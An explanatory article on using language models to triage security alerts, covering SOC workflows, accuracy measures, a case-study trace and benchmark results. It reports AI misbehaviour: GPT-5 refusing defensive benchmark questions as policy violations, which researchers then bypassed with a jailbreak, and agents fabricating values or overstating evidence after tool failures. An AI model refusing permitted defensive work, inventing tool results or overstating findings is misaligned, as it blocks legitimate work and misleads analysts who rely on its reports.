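# Language models in security alert triage: how reliable their recommendations are, how analysts review them, and what records allow a decision to be reconstructed

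## What is alert triage, and where do language models come in?

Alert triage is the first decision a security team makes about a warning from its monitoring systems. An analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it, passing it on for deeper investigation. The team that does this work is the security operations center (SOC), which watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations staff their own SOC, and others hire a managed provider that watches many customers. SOCs now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for tasks ranging from answering analysts' questions to closing alerts before anyone has looked at them.

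Servers, laptops, firewalls and cloud services log what happens on them, and detection tools search that activity for signs of attack. Suricata, for instance, compares network traffic with signatures, which are written patterns of known attacks. Other tools model normal behavior and flag departures from it. The resulting alerts go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs and alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the SIEM converts the records to a common format, applies correlation rules that join related events, and ranks the results. A single failed login means little, but a rule might match a hundred failed logins followed by a successful one from a country where the company has no staff. Some practitioners call the SIEM's output an alarm to distinguish it from the raw alerts that fed it, so anyone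 comparing counts needs to know which of the two a source has counted.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labor. Tier 1 analysts, often the most junior, take alerts from the queue and judge whether each is valid and how serious it is. They consider threat intelligence (information about attackers and the addresses and files they use), the importance of the machine involved and its known weaknesses. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 escalates in depth and start the repair. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed. Small teams can be less formal. One security chief told Alahmadi and colleagues that an analyst in doubt asks the manager, who sits three feet away.

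### Real attacks, false alarms and benign triggers

An alert may come from a real attack, or it may be a false alarm or a benign trigger. In a false alarm, the rule fires although nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the rule matches what its author intended, but the activity is legitimate. One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed gave the example of signatures that detect outdated versions of Java, which work correctly but produce many alerts because many companies run old Java. Another interviewee's team saw a large amount of unfamiliar network traffic and asked the networking staff, who didn't know what it was either. The cause was a new security tool that someone had deployed without telling the SOC.

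The line between false alarms and benign triggers is not always clear. One customer of a managed SOC sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Although the rule was poor, the SOC felt it could not switch it off.

False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. Better-written rules reduce false alarms, but a benign trigger often carries no sign that it is benign. The explanation is in a change ticket, a contract with a penetration tester or a colleague's memory, and an analyst or a language model without access to it can only guess. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's SOC had not documented all its benign triggers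 well, so the researchers went through each type of alert by hand with two of its analysts. About 38% of the benign triggers came from external penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that an organization permits.

Yang and colleagues classify a real attack that failed separately, as an attack attempt. Other SOCs count it as a true positive or a false positive, whichever they prefer, and this causes much confusion in the statistics.

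### Why a wrong closure is worse than a needless escalation

An analyst who escalates a harmless alert wastes perhaps half an hour of someone's time, based on how long a manual investigation took in the SOC of Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM. The person who receives the alert discovers the mistake by investigating it. If the analyst instead closes an alert from a real attack (a missed attack, or false negative), nobody may look at it again unless the intruder sets off another alert or someone reviews a sample of closed cases. A SOC can therefore count its needless escalations fairly easily and still have little idea how many attacks it has missed.

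Needless escalations waste analysts' time, and they can also make analysts less careful with later alerts. In 2013 attackers broke into the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A detection tool caught the malware and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been skeptical of the tool. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) say that analysts facing a long stream of worthless alerts write blanket rules to suppress them, skim by severity label and rely too heavily on the tool's own score, all of which make a missed attack more likely.

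Analysts have incentives both to escalate alerts and to close them. Those at managed security providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass many alerts on to customers as a precaution, partly for fear of fines. Elsewhere, managers judge analysts by the number of tickets they close.

### How many alerts, and how many of them are false?

The 99% in the title of the 2022 study comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers, so the number is weak evidence of the tools' quality. They interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs and surveyed 20. In the survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while a few in large enterprises received over 100,000 with fewer than 20 analysts to handle them. One respondent found one real threat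 per 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200. The samples were small, and the results are now mostly of historical interest.

Yang and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts that a supercomputing center's network monitor produced between 2018 and 2022. The center's security operations center (SOC) had nine people. The monitor produced about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Of the roughly 14 million alerts in the later period, 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attempts, 24% had no cause the researchers could identify, and 0.01% belonged to successful attacks.

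Even that 0.01% gives too favorable a picture, because 1,101 of the 1,154 alerts that Yang and colleagues could tie to particular attacks came from one break-in through a misconfigured database. A case of cryptocurrency mining from an internal account left a single alert out of a total of 24,921. Four of the eleven successful attacks in those years could not be detected from the network alerts, so even perfect triage of those alerts would have missed them. For two more, the incident reports suggest that alerts had fired, but the logs were missing. The center runs an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

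Accuracy is not an informative measure when real attacks are this rare. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and that a classifier judges both harmful and harmless alerts correctly 99% of the time. It will probably catch the attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless alerts. A system that closed all 10,000 alerts would be 99.99% accurate and would miss the attack. Ndichu and colleagues call this base-rate problem a primary driver of alert fatigue, and their current field evidence for it still comes from the supercomputing center.

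Newer figures for alert volume are lower, at least for the alerts that reach people. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift in large enterprises. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a SOC with thousands of raw alerts a day, of which hundreds still need manual investigation after filtering and deduplication. In a sample of 596 alerts from that SOC, over half were of a new kind, which limits any method that relies on the outcomes of similar past alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, though it also cites reports of well over 10,000. At half an hour each, 100 alerts a day would take 50 hours of work.

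The published rates disagree badly, partly because some count raw sensor alerts and others count alerts that have survived filtering. Differences in what "false" means matter at least as much. In the managed SOC behind *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), an alert counts as a true positive only if it led to an incident report to the customer, and the SOC does not report most unsuccessful attacks. At the supercomputing center, the share of the same alerts that counts as true is 0.01% if only successful attacks qualify, 27% if failed attempts are included, and 76% if benign triggers are also included on the ground that the rule fired correctly.

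Sources also use different denominators. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious, whereas the analyst who said 99% meant a share of all alerts. SOCs also tune their rules very differently. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects reports from SOCs that adopted risk-based alerting, a method that adds up suspicious signs about a user or machine before it raises an alert. One SOC reported that its true positive rate rose from about 7% to 33%, and another that its false positives fell from 78% to 48%. A claim that "X% of alerts are false" therefore means very little unless readers know how the rate was defined and how the SOC tuned its rules.

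### Four degrees of delegation

Automation in the SOC is older than language models. From late 2020, the supercomputing center's router handled 45% of its network alerts by automatically blocking the addresses involved. But such systems follow fixed rules, and practitioners did not trust them to make judgments. In the 2022 survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 respondents agreed that automated systems could not carry out detection and preliminary analysis alone, and only two used tools based on machine learning.

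A language model can read logs, tickets and threat reports in whatever format they arrive, and can explain an alert in prose. Models have also become cheaper, and Elastic's head of security credits lower costs and better models for the company's ability to give every alert a confidence score (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Products built on these models differ most in how much they decide before a person reviews the alert.

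Chat assistants have the least authority. During an investigation, an analyst can ask Elastic AI Assistant, for example, for relevant tickets, internal articles and playbooks. The analyst still does the triage. A wrong answer can mislead the analyst, but the assistant takes no action on its own.

A drafting tool goes further and writes a document that the analyst would otherwise write. *Intezer launches custom AI agents for security teams* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a beta version in which customers of the security company Intezer build their own agents for reports, handover notes and similar routines. Intezer had noticed that over a third of conversations with its chat functions were repeated requests of the same sort. Sumo Logic, another SIEM vendor, offers something similar. *How the SOC Analyst Agent cuts investigation time* (Sumo Logic, 2026) follows a case from an automatic verdict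 (the judgment that an alert is benign, malicious or uncertain) to an incident report.

Some SOCs go further and have an agent investigate an alert before anyone opens it. Cisco and its subsidiary Splunk ran such a SOC for the Cisco Live conference in 2026. Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Machine Speed, Human Judgment* that AI sped up triage and investigation there, while analysts kept the decisions on validation, escalation and response. Riley (2026) reports in *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* that SentinelOne, which sells protection for computers and servers, made a similar change to its Purple AI in June 2026. The analyst still decides, but starts from a finished account of the case. It is unclear how much analysts still decide in practice, since those in Elastic's own SOC now clear most alerts with a single click in the messaging program Slack.

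Agents that close alerts themselves have the most authority. A current example is Elastic's AlertZero, a set of features released in stages. *Journey to AlertZero* explains that in version 9.5 of Elastic's security product, the customer picks which detection rules the system may handle. When one of those rules fires, the software gathers the alert's details, related alerts and the outcomes of earlier alerts. It then classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, and attaches a note with its confidence and reasons. It can close the alert only if the customer has switched on automatic closing, which is off by default, and it has classified the alert as a false positive with confidence above a threshold the customer sets.

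Elastic's version 9.6, from November 2026, adds agents called Workers. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes six of them, all in technical preview. They run on a schedule or when an alert arrives, then propose an action such as closing a false positive or cutting a machine off from the network. Customers choose how much freedom to allow, though not every Worker offers every level. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve each proposed action. In Assisted mode, a Worker can investigate detection rules and coverage gaps on its own but needs approval to change anything. In Supervised mode, it carries out selected actions and analysts review the results afterward. When an analyst approves an action, it runs with that analyst's privileges and the system records it as the analyst's decision, however long the analyst spent reviewing it.

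### Adoption and trust in late 2026

*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs. In the survey, 39% of respondents had AI in full production across tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. The survey also found that SOCs never investigate or validate 55% of alerts, and that only 2% of organizations fully investigate every alert. Dropzone gains if buyers believe that their competitors have already adopted such tools and that human teams cannot keep up, so both findings would benefit from independent confirmation. "Autonomous investigations" is also a loose category, since it can include both agents that prepare a case for a person and agents that close the case alone.

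Kelly reports that trust still lags behind use, and vendors' own advice suggests the same. Elastic tells customers to start with notes and tags, compare them with what their analysts would have done, and then allow automatic closing one rule at a time, while monitoring missed attacks more closely than queue length. In Elastic's own SOC, AI closes 12% of cases without a person, although the company says 92% of its verdicts there are correct. If Intezer's figure is right, its customers delegate far more. Mitchell reports that Intezer's system investigates every alert and escalates fewer than 2% for human review.

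## How does an assistant get from an alert to a recommendation?

A language model takes in and produces text but cannot search a log by itself. An assistant, meaning any language-model system that investigates alerts or drafts recommendations, therefore needs ordinary software to run the searches. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the standard loop. The software sends the model its instructions and the task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a log search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model, which either makes another request or writes its final answer.

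A triage assistant's standing instructions, called the system prompt, describe the job, the order of the checks and the form of the report. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, includes most of one such prompt. The model's instructions are to look up the external address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many security vendors' scanners. The model should then identify the device and its user, and write a report with at most two recommendations. The prompt also includes a warning against relying too much on VirusTotal.

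The system prompt, the alert and the results so far must all fit into the context window, the amount of text that the model can process at once. The model's only other information is what it learned in training, so it cannot take an undocumented penetration test into account.

A request to another system is a tool call, and the tool interface defines which calls the model can make. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, a test environment where assistants investigate recorded activity through a working SIEM. Its interface offers four kinds of search and a list of the machines on the network. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in a later version of the workshop paper's assistant. Its tools can only read data, so an investigation that goes wrong wastes time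 but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. The software also checks the form of each request before running it.

Many assistants also give their final answer in a fixed form, called an output schema. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), the form has fields for the verdict, a short rationale, and the addresses, accounts and files involved. Other software can then route the alert without interpreting prose. A schema check can confirm that the model gave a reason, but not that the reason is correct.

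The loop ends when the model writes its answer or uses up its budget. Tsegai and colleagues allowed a standard agent five tool calls per alert. According to *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, Google's documentation for a commercial product, an investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most, and ends early if the agent first classifies the alert as low risk. The later version of the university assistant reports a run as failed if it exceeds its time limit, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished investigation for a finding.

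### A suspected connection to a command server

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou of the University of South Florida based their assistant on what two researchers learned while working as entry-level analysts in a university security operations center. The assistant used gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and ran on local hardware to keep sensitive data inside the organization.

The alert was dated November 19, 2025. One of the organization's addresses had contacted an external address, 100.25.116.109, over an encrypted connection. The signature that triggered the alert linked the traffic to the domain rt-guard.com and to a backdoor called SteamCleanup, malware that lets an outsider control a computer. An infected machine may have contacted its command-and-control server, which attackers use to send it instructions.

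The agent first searched Splunk for traffic between the two addresses. The row printed in the paper records a connection at 19:23:15 UTC, about a minute after the time in the alert. It went to port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web traffic, while the alert concerned port 443, which normally carries encrypted traffic. The row therefore describes a different connection from the one in the alert, and the final report does not mention the difference.

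The next step was a reputation lookup on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address. The result did, however, associate the address with a malicious domain. These findings are compatible because one address can host many sites and attackers can move a domain between addresses.

The agent still had to find the machine. Many devices can share one external address, so it searched the network logs in Microsoft Sentinel, another SIEM, for the internal address behind it. It found a connection to the right external address on port 443 at 19:25:54. Because internal addresses are often temporary, the agent then checked the records of DHCP, the service that assigns them, and obtained the device's name and hardware address. The DHCP entry is timed 14:23:35 Eastern (19:23:35 UTC), which fits the other records. Finally, the agent looked in the organization's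 Azure AD directory and found a Windows device and its owner's name.

From this the model wrote a short report. Some of its statements repeat what the tools returned, and others are conclusions that the model drew:

| Statement in the report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A named internal device contacted the external address on November 19 | Tool results, which the model joined across Sentinel and DHCP |
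| The connection used encryption (TLS) | The alert |
| 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain | Tool result from VirusTotal |
| The domain is a "confirmed" SteamCleanup command server | Inference from the signature and the VirusTotal result |
| Repeated connections indicate malicious beaconing, meaning regular check-ins with a controller | Inference |
| The device is likely compromised | Inference |
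| The SOC should contain the device and block the domain and IP address | Recommendation based on those inferences |

The VirusTotal count and the claim of confirmation appear in the same sentence of the report, so a reader could easily take both for tool output.

The inference about the domain was sound. *Distribution of Backdoor Malware with Legitimate Signature, Disguised as Steam Cleanup Tool*, an analysis by the security company AhnLab, lists rt-guard.com as a command server for malware that poses as SteamCleaner, which deletes a gaming platform's junk files. But the agent's trace, the ordered record of what it received, requested and wrote, contains no such analysis, so "confirmed" was too strong a word for a signature match and 17 detections.

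The claim of beaconing has less support. The two printed connections are less than three minutes apart and went to different ports. AhnLab found that the malware's scheduled tasks run at startup and every hour, so several hours of logs would have been a better test. The agent also had not examined the suspect computer, and the trace contains nothing from it except its identity. An analyst could check the computer for a scheduled task, WiFiSpeedScheduler, and an installation folder, both named in AhnLab's analysis. Even so, "likely compromised" is a reasonable judgment on this evidence.

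The prompt in the paper's appendix is probably not the exact one that produced the report. It tells the model to write out the query for the internal address and wait for a person to run it, but in the published trace the agent does that lookup itself.

### Several agents, or queries chosen in advance

In the university's assistant, one model plans the searches, interprets the results and reaches the verdict. CORTEX divides this work among several agents. An orchestrator manages the process, and a behavior analysis agent assigns the alert to one or more workflows, such as those for unusual logins or new accounts. Evidence agents then run the searches that each workflow prescribes. A reasoning agent combines their findings, and CORTEX escalates the alert if any workflow calls for it.

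In one of the paper's examples, a user logs in from London and, 30 minutes later, from New York. The behavior analysis agent selects the workflow for impossible travel, and an evidence agent retrieves the recent logins. The reasoning agent compares the distance with the time between logins, concludes that the journey was impossible, and escalates the alert.

People wrote many of the decision rules in advance. CORTEX always escalates when someone removes an authentication method from an account, while the guest workflow does not escalate if the guest account has no administrator rights. The workflow for PowerShell, a Windows command tool, escalates only if the code is malicious and the user is an administrator, so it would not escalate malicious code run by an ordinary employee, even if the model recognized the code as malicious. Another workflow might still escalate that alert, but a better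 model would not fix the rule. *REFINE* (2026) criticizes CORTEX's strategy as static because the strategy cannot update itself when an organization changes its criteria.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, using prompts written for GPT-5-mini, and compared it with a single agent that had the same tools. Their main measure was the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that deserved escalation) with recall (the share of alerts deserving escalation that the system escalated). On alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78 and the single agent 0.66. The reported false positive rate was 14.2% for CORTEX and 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and used about 23,600 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with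 about 4,200.

The paper doesn't report a rate of missed attacks, the most important error. Its definition of the false positive rate is also confusing. Wei and colleagues compute it on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, taken literally, would be alerts that the system wrongly closed. The results also don't establish that dividing the labor caused the improvement, because CORTEX's agents followed calibrated rules for each workflow and the paper doesn't make clear whether the single agent had the same rules. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor, so an independent test would be useful.

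Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA with a different division of labor, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides.

A more restrictive approach is to have people write the queries and let the model choose among them. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes such a workflow. Every investigation starts with the same overview of the logs, including the most frequent signatures and addresses. The model then picks up to four prepared queries. It may add one query of its own and must supply keywords for a text search. Software runs the queries and the text search, and rejects any query that could alter data. Four models recognized an attack far more often with this workflow than without it.

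A second call to the model summarizes the results, and a third reaches a verdict from that summary alone. The third call can send the case back for one more round. A detail that the summary leaves out cannot affect the verdict, even if a search found it.

Prepared queries make it easier to know what the assistant examined, but they can miss evidence that nobody thought to look for. An agent that chooses its own searches can follow an unexpected lead, but it can stop too early. In practice, assistants combine the two approaches. The university's prompt specifies an order of checks, and Google's agent runs a standard set of lookups before planning further searches based on the results.

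### What can change the verdict on the same alert?

How an assistant organizes its investigation can greatly affect its verdict. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common strategies with the same model (GPT-4.1 from April 2025), data and tools. All five caught the same 32 of the 225 attack-related alerts and missed the same 26. For the remaining 167, the verdicts differed between runs. Each strategy ran only once per alert, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

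Replacing the model can have an even larger effect. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA's procedure on 300 alerts, changing only the model. The F1 score ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a model of similar size. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717. Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4.1 made the same number of each kind of error but disagreed on two alerts. A SOC that checks only the overall score before swapping models may therefore get different verdicts on individual alerts, even if the scores match.

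Small changes to the instructions can reverse a verdict. In another ticket from the workshop paper, a signature had flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent relied on the signature and on VirusTotal detections, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the host. The analyst then told it to check the traffic. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which had matched a signature for the database function REVERSE. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The evidence had been available the first time, but the agent had given it too little weight.

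In the later study, analysts could edit the system prompt themselves. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts restarted 14 of 108 tickets in a new thread, nine of them under a different system prompt and one under a different model. The saved prompt therefore needs to be the one used in that run, since the SOC's current default may differ.

The search window determines which events the model can consider. Eilertsen and colleagues used logs from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it, which was too short to establish the hourly pattern of the SteamCleaner malware. Starting too soon can also leave out events, because some logs arrive late. Google's agent waits five minutes by default, and customers can extend the delay to 20. The choice of logs also matters. One analyst in the university SOC told the assistant that it had found nothing in Microsoft Defender because it had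 searched only one of the logs there.

A tool can also fail, and the model may not recognize it. ALERT-BENCH records a rejected query separately from a successful query that found nothing, because only the second is evidence about what happened on the network. At the university, two calls failed visibly, one because the model sent an IP address to a tool that accepts domains. On 12 tickets, the tools did not retrieve details of the device, user or traffic, and analysts had to supply them by hand.

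Tool failures are harder to handle when the tool reports no error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models on general tasks with deliberately broken tools. The models responded as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how often they recognized the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none. Asking the models to check each result did not close the gap.

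*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines what agents do when a tool does not supply a value they need. Agents invented the value, or a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave them an explicit way to report a failure reduced this rate about tenfold. Such a sentence should help when data is missing, but it is less likely to help when the data looks complete and is wrong.

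Incomplete tool results seem to be especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and the rate reached 38% when the tool returned partial data. When the tool refused outright, agents mostly reported that they could not finish. None of these three studies tested alert triage, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a SOC's assistant will fabricate evidence.

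Results can be incomplete even when every tool works. A log search may return far more text than fits in the context window, so the software has to shorten it. In Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow, each query returns at most five rows. This is enough to show the most frequent signatures, but it could omit an important signature that fired only once.

Saving the full output to a file avoids cutting it, but the model then has to find the relevant part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared the two methods using a chemistry simulator whose reports run to more than 800,000 characters. Agents that consulted a saved file through an outline computed the correct value about as often as agents that received the report directly, but they gave it as their answer less often.

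Two runs can differ even when all of this is held constant. A model generates text one token at a time, usually picking each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. If a different choice leads to a different first search, the model has different evidence for every later step. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeated the same tasks with several models that are now dated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions per task, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2.

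Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model repeat itself exactly in practice, though in theory it should. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3-32B ten times at that setting, and the share of tasks it solved varied from 19.8% to 25.2%. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test of alert investigation, Gemma 3 27B examined the same harmless logs 100 times and called the alert benign in 52 runs and uncertain in 48. Google's product lists each repeated investigation as a separate entry, so an analyst can see when a second run reached a different verdict.

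## How often are the recommendations right?

Accuracy is not very informative when attacks are rare, so a SOC needs other measures to judge an assistant. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 alerts come from attacks, and that an assistant correctly judges 95% of both the attacks and the harmless alerts. It escalates 47 or 48 attacks and about 498 harmless alerts, so fewer than 9% of its roughly 545 escalations are attacks. It also closes two or three attacks. The table compares this assistant with a script that closes every alert.

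| Measure | Meaning | 95% right on each class | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | 95% | 99.5% |
| Recall | Share of attack alerts that the assistant escalates | 95% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | Share of attack alerts that it closes | 5% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that come from attacks | 8.7% | None escalated |
| Escalated share | Share of all alerts that go to a person | 5.5% | 0% |
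| Benign share of closed alerts | Share of closed alerts that are truly harmless | 99.97% | 99.5% |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. Neither depends on how common attacks are, so a SOC can apply them to its own alerts if the attacks resemble those in the test. Precision depends heavily on the share of alerts that come from attacks. If that share were half, the same assistant would have a precision of 95%.

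The share of closed alerts that are benign matters to any SOC that lets software close them, but when attacks are rare, it is very high for almost any system. It is also hard to check. With two or three attacks among 9,455 closed alerts, a random sample of 500 would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including any of them.

### Tests with staged attacks

Researchers know which alerts are real when they stage the attacks themselves or use recordings of staged attacks. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which describes SIABench, a benchmark from Concordia University and Defence Research and Development Canada. They ran two detection tools, Snort and Suricata, on two public collections of network traffic and built 135 triage scenarios from the alerts. In each scenario, the assistant received an alert and a recording of the traffic,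 could run command-line tools, and had to decide whether the alert was a true or false positive.

| Model | TII-SSRC-23: attacks recognized | TII-SSRC-23: false alerts recognized | CIC-IDS2017: attacks recognized | CIC-IDS2017: false alerts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
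| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate, with three errors in 135, but all three were missed attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made eight errors, only one of which was a missed attack. A SOC that cares most about missed attacks might therefore prefer Claude, although a difference of two attacks in 55 could easily be due to chance.

The mix of alerts in SIABench also inflates precision. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an alert an attack, it was right 89% of the time. With the same error rates on the 10,000 alerts above, it would escalate about 870 harmless alerts and 49 attacks, for a precision of about 5%. GPT-5 made no errors on harmless alerts, but it was tested on only 80 of them, so its true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, which would mean around 370 needless escalations.

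GPT-5 also refused to answer some of the benchmark's defensive questions, classifying them as violations of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues completed the tests with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions. A SOC could hardly rely on a jailbreak for triage, so it should count refusals as failures when it tests a model.

Deciding whether an alert is real was much easier for these models than working out what an attacker had done. SIABench also contains 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per investigation, but got every question right in only eight of the 25.

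*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, created by replaying 129 anonymized incident patterns in controlled cloud environments. The agent detected 97.1% of the true positives and rejected 73.4% of the false positives. On the 10,000 alerts above, it would catch 48 or 49 of the 50 attacks but escalate about 2,650 harmless alerts. That might suit a team that wants help with investigations, but it would leave analysts with over a quarter of the queue.

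#### The effect of giving the model evidence

The same model can be useless or accurate depending on the evidence it receives. Eilertsen and colleagues, at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, measured this with the prepared queries described earlier. They took logs from one web server during a staged attack and during a quiet period. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs. In the baseline, the models saw only the alert and an overview of the logs, and could not run queries or search the text.

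| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with queries | Harmless logs, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 uncertain | 100 malicious | 100 uncertain |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 uncertain, 1 benign | 94 malicious, 6 uncertain | 89 benign, 10 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 uncertain, 35 benign | 95 malicious, 2 uncertain, 3 benign | 85 benign, 14 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 benign | 81 malicious, 15 uncertain, 4 benign | 52 benign, 48 uncertain |

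The models recognized the attack in 92.5% of runs on average with the queries, but in none of the 100 runs per model without them. The paper's text describes the baseline models as calling the attack benign, but its results show that verdict in only 136 of 400 runs and "uncertain" in the other 264.

The distinction matters because a SOC would presumably pass uncertain cases to an analyst. On that assumption, GPT-5-mini didn't miss the attack even in the baseline, but it didn't save any work either. With the queries, it separated the attack from the harmless logs perfectly but still never labeled the harmless logs benign. It could help analysts decide what to look at first, but it wouldn't close any alerts. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, closed 89 of 100 harmless cases and never closed the attack.

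The 100 runs measure how consistently each model judged one attack, not how many different attacks it would catch. The attack was also fairly conspicuous, since the logs contained 286 failed logins for one user and the prompt told the model to look for repeated login failures. The study is good evidence that a model needs access to the logs, but weak evidence about what share of attacks it would catch in a working SOC.

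#### A test of Gemini 4

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models of late 2026. The test used simulated activity at a large cloud provider. Other software combined weak signals into alerts, and Gemini 4 decided which to close. It cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack.

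An attack can still be noticed after such an alert is closed, because another alert from the same attack may reach an analyst. Canale therefore also counted the attacks that had no alerts left, which were 12 of the 39 that the earlier software had detected. This count is more useful to a SOC than the share of alerts closed in error, but it requires knowing which alerts belong to the same attack.

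In a later design, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Across three simulations, the earlier software detected 127 attacks. For 102 of them, an alert reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 attacks, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it dismissed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions.

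The improvement came mainly from a change in how Canale's software combined signals, which made one attack produce alerts on several of the accounts and machines involved. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the old method and 67% with the new one, at the same false positive rate. The policy limiting what the model could close stopped it from closing four attacks across three simulations. Canale ran the model at low reasoning effort, which may have hurt its results, but the simulation had complete logs and reliable records of device ownership, which few SOCs have.

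### Tests on real alerts

Tests on real alerts are more realistic than simulations, but nobody knows for certain which of the alerts came from attacks. The largest recent test comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors customers' computers. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on 388,336 Windows alerts that human analysts had labeled malicious or benign. The model's verdict matched the analysts' label for 82.6% of 42,686 alerts from a later week.

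That score covers every alert, including those on which the model was unsure. To decide which alerts could be closed automatically, the researchers trained a second model to estimate whether each verdict was correct. The SOC's analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were benign, so the researchers chose a confidence threshold that met this standard on two weeks of data. On the following week's data, the share fell to 90.8%, so about nine in every 100 alerts that the system would have closed were malicious according to the analysts' labels.

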